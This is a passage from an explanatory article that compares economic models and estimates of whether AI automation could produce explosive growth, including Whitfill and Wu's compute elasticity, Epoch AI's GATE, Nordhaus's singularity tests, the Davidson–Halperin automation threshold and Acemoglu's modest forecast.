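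Davidson and co-authors' condition still requires full automation eventually. At a σ of 0.3, each thousandfold increase in AI relative to human labor has to cut the tasks left to people by more than 99%. If people permanently kept 5% of tasks, output could never exceed about 72 times what people would produce by doing everything themselves. That would allow a long period of explosive growth, but not a singularity. Jones and Tonetti's candidates for lasting human work include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The last tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate, so the condition could hold for years and then fail. Testing it requires a measure of how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti had to get from ChatGPT.

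### Computing power and researchers

A software intelligence explosion depends on a different σ, between computing power and research labor. If this σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if each improvement in software made the next one easier to find, but then human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

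Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this σ from AI companies' spending. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies raise computing power per employee by more than 1% when its relative price falls by 1%, computing power and researchers are substitutes. The estimated response was 2.58%, so the estimate of σ is 2.58.

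Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's best models. As those models grew, each experiment needed so much more computing power that its cost rose faster than wages, even though computing was getting cheaper. The companies still didn't run fewer experiments per researcher, which they would have done if people were a good substitute for experiments. The estimate of σ between experiments and labor is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which experiments and labor are perfect complements.

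The same spending implies easy substitution if the input is computing power, which got cheaper, and almost none if the input is large experiments, which got more expensive. Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right, and each has a problem. If the first were correct, adding the size of the companies' models to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but it did. The problem with the second is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing by company and year, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-sized experiments constant by construction, so it can't be used to estimate how companies respond to prices.

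The gap between the two estimates matters for r because the correction to the software estimates for a fixed stock of chips was calculated with σ set to exactly 1. If σ were 2.58, the correction would eventually disappear, while if σ were near zero, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve almost nothing.

### The remote-work estimate

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, asked what would happen if AI took over only the work that people can do from home. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it labeled 34% of them as remote. To estimate σ between remote and in-person work, he used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment. About a third of US workers suddenly went remote, yet GDP fell by only about 9%, partly because millions of people had stopped working altogether. Fitting a production function to US data since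 2008 gave a σ of 12.9.

Barnett advises taking this number with "a huge grain of salt". He also drew on studies of skilled and unskilled labor, where σ may be about 4. His pessimistic lower bound was 0.5, a value economists often assume for food and other goods. He then modeled a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in the remote workforce, with half of the displaced workers taking in-person jobs. US GDP doubles at a σ of 0.5 and grows more than tenfold at a σ of 10, which he thinks is more realistic.

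The pandemic is a poor test of how easily remote work substitutes for in-person work. An accountant who works from home is still doing accounting, so output can hold up without remote work replacing in-person work. The tasks that went online were also the ones best suited to it, and government spending supported the economy throughout. Barnett considers whether GDP held up because far more than a third of work can be done remotely, and argues that automating it would then have a huge effect. But the effect would be much smaller than tenfold if σ is low. With a σ of 0.5 and a remote share of 60%, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 2.5-fold gain.

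An estimate of σ that is correct for small changes might not hold for a thousandfold increase. A clinic can replace many of its appointments with video calls, but after that, adding remote doctors won't help with care that must be given in person, such as setting broken bones, so σ between remote and in-person care drops sharply. The lower bound of 0.5 may also be too high, since Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ between tasks is lower.

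### Nordhaus's singularity tests

Nordhaus looked for signs in economic statistics that explosive growth was approaching. In his model, an economy uses labor and information capital, such as computers and software. If σ between them is above 1 and the capital keeps improving, information capital earns a growing share of income and growth keeps speeding up. In one example, the number of workers is constant, σ is 1.25 and the productivity of capital rises by 10% a year. Growth is unremarkable for decades, but after about 70 years it is too high to fit on his chart.

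Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to US data up to about 2015, counting growth of 20% a year as a singularity. He also checked consumer spending, which was shifting slightly away from the goods whose prices fell fastest. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows 12 indicators, including three of his tests. The table compares his results with the lab's July 2026 ratings.

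| Sign of a coming singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's 2026 rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| σ between capital and labor above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Not used: hard to estimate consistently |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Rising capital share of income | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio was slowly falling | Not used: an explosion could lower the ratio |
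| Rising share of information capital | Positive, but more than 100 years away | Mild for equipment, strong for software and R&D |
| Unmeasured productivity gains from computing | Negative | Not used: no regular data |

Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near". The Stanford lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation, and its "strong" ratings mean less than they seem to because it compares each indicator with what would be likely if the indicator's trend had gone flat in 2010. A share that has kept rising at its old pace can therefore count as strong evidence, and the lab's notes describe capital's share as continuing its historical trend.

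Nordhaus estimated when explosive growth would begin by extending past trends in a straight line until capital's share of income reached 80%, the point at which growth passes 20% a year in his simulation. But the process he was testing for accelerates, so a straight line will put the date too late. His negative results also don't rule out a distant explosion, because growth can stay low for decades first. In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, growth is still only 2.5% a year in 2075 in the case where it eventually explodes.

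New data would help most on the productivity test, but the recent figures conflict. US output per hour grew by about 2.5% over the year to early 2026, which would be a clear improvement if it lasted. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that TFP rose by only 0.07% over the same period after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* still expresses "cautious optimism" because a similar gap between the two measures opened in the 1990s, before the benefits of that decade's technology boom became clear.

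## What happens when the estimates are combined into a forecast

To forecast growth, economists have to combine r, σ and a path for automation in one model, but they have no firm estimate of any of the three. Critics argue that such a forecast only restates its assumptions. Samuel Hammond made this charge in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), which responds to Davidson's 2021 study and to Erdil and Besiroglu's paper. He argues that if AI can replace every worker and companies can build as much of it as they like, every important input can be accumulated, and explosive growth follows "trivially".

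He also objects that the result is highly sensitive to small differences in parameter values. In the simplest model of this kind, technology is fixed and output is proportional to K^b. If b is slightly below 1, growth eventually fades, but if b is slightly above 1, output reaches infinity at a finite date.

The conclusion is contained in the assumptions, as it is in every model, including those that forecast 2% growth. The knife-edge complaint also fits Erdil and Besiroglu's condition poorly, because r + b exceeds 1 for a wide range of values once automation is complete. Hammond's doubt that r would stay at 0.32 with a vastly larger research workforce is a stronger objection. He expects r to fall toward zero without a major breakthrough, so that AI causes a dramatic but temporary speed-up. But he has no estimate of how fast r would fall, so his forecast also depends on an unmeasured input.

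A more useful test is to vary the inputs within the range the evidence allows and see which conclusions still hold. A conclusion is fragile if a small change in the inputs reverses it. It is also suspect if no change can reverse it, because then it follows from the form of the equations rather than from the estimates.

### The compute-centric takeoff model

Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), simulated how quickly AI would go from doing some human work to doing all of it. In his model, AI's abilities depend on "effective compute", which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His median guess was that training an AI to do every job would take 10^36 FLOP (a FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation). He also had to guess how much less it would take to train an AI that can do only the easier jobs, and he calls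 this difference the FLOP gap. For computer chips he used an r of 5.2, based on graphics processors from 2006 to 2022.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarizes the headline result as about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. This number follows almost directly from the FLOP gap, which nobody has measured. For illustration, if the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows 20-fold a year, the transition takes about three years. If the gap is 100 million-fold, it takes about six, unless growth in compute speeds up along the way.

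Other choices are also open to dispute. Davidson assumed that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks immediately, and he left out limits on training data. He made weak links constrain the production of goods much more than research, because he thinks billions of fast copies of the best minds could speed up research far more than increase the supply of goods and services. A fairly modest claim still holds: AI can improve smoothly and still take over most work within years, as long as effective compute keeps growing several-fold a year.

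### How GATE turns investment into growth

Davidson's model didn't explain why companies would invest, which he considered a significant weakness. He assumed that spending would surge once enough companies noticed AI's potential. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, instead derives investment within the model.

GATE begins with a planner who knows the future and divides each year's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. A dollar of chips initially provides 10^18 operations a year. Research makes chips cheaper and algorithms more efficient, following Charles Jones's equation, with an r of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. But the research input is money, and GATE assumes that 1% more spending adds only about 0.35% more research labor, so the two values measured against spending are about 1.8 and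 0.44. Costs rise steeply when chips are built faster, 30% of chips wear out each year, and research slows as hardware and software approach fixed limits.

The planner uses the resulting effective compute to train larger models or to run existing ones. At first, AI can do 10% of tasks. With the default settings, that share begins to rise when training compute reaches roughly 10^30.5 FLOP and reaches 100% at 10^36.5 FLOP, which is about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of the simulation. Between those points, each tenfold increase in training compute automates about another 15% of tasks. Running a model for longer can substitute for some training.

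GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" on a task by dividing the computing power assigned to the task by the amount it needs. Digital workers do the same job as people in any task that AI can perform. The model then combines all the tasks, with σ between tasks at about 0.61, and adds ordinary capital to get output. Some of this output pays for more chips and research, and the cycle repeats. GATE holds all technology outside AI constant, so its growth comes from adding workers and capital. It leaves out wider technological progress partly because including it would often make growth hyperbolic, which the model's method of choosing investment can't easily handle.

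Many of the defaults rest on thin evidence. The 10^36.5 comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution, and its allowed range is 10^33 to 10^41. The exponent λ, for both chips and AI software, comes from the chess data that Erdil and colleagues analyzed. The σ of 0.61 is a rough midpoint of published estimates of σ between capital and labor, but σ between capital and labor should be an upper limit on σ between tasks. The choice of σ makes a big difference to the early gains. Suppose AI could do a third of all labor tasks in unlimited amounts and no workers changed jobs. Before any new investment, output would rise by about 50% with σ at 0.61, but by only 12% with σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

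### What GATE's results can support

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe how the forecast changes with the model's settings. With the default settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do 50% to 70%. Much tighter weak links usually don't prevent a large acceleration. They also add three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors fear that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

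In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3%. Potlogea and Ho consider this "extremely unlikely". In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the odds at around one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that output would have to rise that fast on average across the whole world economy, including mines where people dig by hand.

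GATE's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. Big AI companies spent around $200 billion in 2024. Adding the research and investor brakes lowers the planner's spending only from 24% to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap between the planner's spending and actual spending, but they see it as some evidence that the world is investing too little. The gap is at least as good evidence that the model is wrong, since spending is one of the few things in GATE that anyone can already check.

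Benzell and Fradkin tried the public version of the model. Fradkin reduced the range of compute over which automation happens, and the jump in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Benzell entered the highest compute requirement the website would accept and still got 10% growth within a decade. He argued that a model like this should at least allow for the possibility of no takeoff.

GATE assumes that full automation is always possible with enough compute. Investors in the model can be made to doubt this, but they always turn out to be wrong, because the paper is about the transition to AI that can do everything. GATE also assumes that AI can do physical work without robots. Changing the parameter values can delay the acceleration, but these assumptions make it very hard to avoid. Potlogea and Ho's runs are therefore good evidence that weak links needn't hold growth down on the way to full automation,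 but they don't show whether full automation will happen.

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, admired how it connects AI engineering to growth theory and recommended publication. His main concern was that the model holds σ between tasks constant. AI might make experienced staff more valuable today by doing routine work, then later supervise or replace them. Golub thought many of the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile if σ changed over time or differed across the economy. Benzell similarly objected to using one σ for every pair of tasks, because it requires judging, for example, how well trimming a hedge substitutes for driving a bus.

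Epoch AI doesn't present GATE's 23% as its own forecast. In its guide to the model, it calls the results conditional on the assumptions and describes the numbers as much more "uncertain and unreliable" than the general patterns. When it announced GATE, it summarized the growth pattern as 2 to 20 times the recent average while automation is under way. That range runs from 6% a year, which would be remarkable but not explosive, to 60%.

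### How much automation an explosion needs

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, don't assume full automation. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek instead ask how much automation it would take, in which parts of the economy, for growth to accelerate without end. With their central values, the condition is

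fY + 1·fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA > 1

where f is the share of tasks that AI performs in goods production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and general research (A). The numbers 1 and 5 are r for software and hardware. The 0.53 matches an r of 0.32 if labor earns 60% of income and part of the extra output goes into ordinary capital, since 0.32/0.6 is 0.53.

The condition comes from tracing the effects of a 1% increase in AI labor. Goods output rises by fY%, which pays for fY% more chips. Software eventually improves by fS%, so each chip can do more work, and chips improve by 5 × fH%. General research raises output by a further 0.53 × fA%. If these effects together add more than another 1% of AI labor, the next increase is larger than the last.

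The table gives the sum for several cases, with the hardware value at 5 and then at 1. Growth explodes when the sum is above 1.

| What AI does | Sum if hardware r is 5 | Sum if hardware r is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% of tasks in all four sectors | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| 30% of tasks in all four sectors | 2.26 | 1.06 |
| Half of goods production and general research, nothing else | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 1.00 | 0.20 |
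| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 | 1.13 |

If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, a share of about 13% is enough to set off an explosion. Cutting the hardware value from 5 to 1 raises this to 28%, which is still far short of full automation. Partial automation could therefore be enough even after a large change in the most influential number. The value of 5 does need scrutiny. It implies that AI could set off an explosion by doing just over a fifth of hardware research and no other work, but it is estimated from past decades of chipmaking, and returns could fall as chips approach physical limits. GATE, for example, caps hardware efficiency at 100,000 times its present level.

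The result for software alone is fragile because an r of 1 is exactly at the threshold and the estimates fall on both sides of it. If 5% of the other sectors are automated, software r only has to exceed 0.67. But if software r is 0.8 and hardware r is 1, the sum is 0.93 and growth doesn't explode.

It isn't obvious how to measure f either. In Jones and Tonetti's ChatGPT survey, machines did 81% of tasks in US private business in 2023. Most of those machines shouldn't count toward fY, because the feedback loop requires machines that become more numerous or more capable when AI improves, and they don't. If all 81% counted, AI would need to do only 4% of hardware research to cross the threshold. But a lot of real automation combines AI with older equipment, so it's unclear how much to count, and the condition is sensitive to that choice.

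To estimate how quickly growth could explode, Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. When all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere are automated, simulated output becomes infinite within six years. The simulation uses investment rates of 41% and 25%, which they call unrealistic, so the result shouldn't be read as a forecast of when this will happen. The condition as written also leaves out weak links, although growth can still explode despite them if automation spreads quickly enough.

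### The modest forecasts

The best-known forecast of a small effect is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, multiplied the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. He took about 20% of US work to be exposed to AI and assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all work. On those tasks, AI would cut labor costs by about 27%, or total costs by about 14%. The gain in TFP is then

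0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or about 0.7% over the whole decade. The effect on GDP is somewhat larger because higher productivity attracts investment, but Potlogea and Ho put his forecast at under 2% in ten years.

Acemoglu had to choose each of these inputs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the 27% is the average from two experiments with early AI assistants. If companies automated all the exposed work instead of 23% of it, the gain would rise to 2.9%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method in 2024 with their own reading of the evidence. Their median estimate was an extra 0.68 percentage points of productivity growth a year, or about 7% over a decade, which is ten times Acemoglu's figure. Their estimates run from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, so Acemoglu's result is at the bottom of that range.

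Larger inputs couldn't produce explosive growth, because the formula has no feedback. It assumes that AI doesn't speed up research or build more AI workers, and that automating a task saves money only once. Even if AI did every task in the economy for free, multiplying 100% by 100% would only double productivity over the decade, or about 7% growth a year. The formula is a reasonable approximation for modest cost savings over a short period, but it can't show that AI won't cause explosive growth, because it leaves out the mechanisms that would cause it.

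Potlogea and Ho's broader reply to the skeptics is that growth in GATE usually accelerated even after they tried to slow it down. They worry that adding bottlenecks until the results looked normal would just force the model to give the answer they wanted. They conclude that nobody should put the chance of 30% growth this century below 1% or above 99%, and they find the confidence of most economists who doubt it hard to justify.

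They are probably right about the extremes, because no one has measured the inputs well. But GATE gives economists little reason to change their minds if they doubt that AI will ever do nearly all human work.
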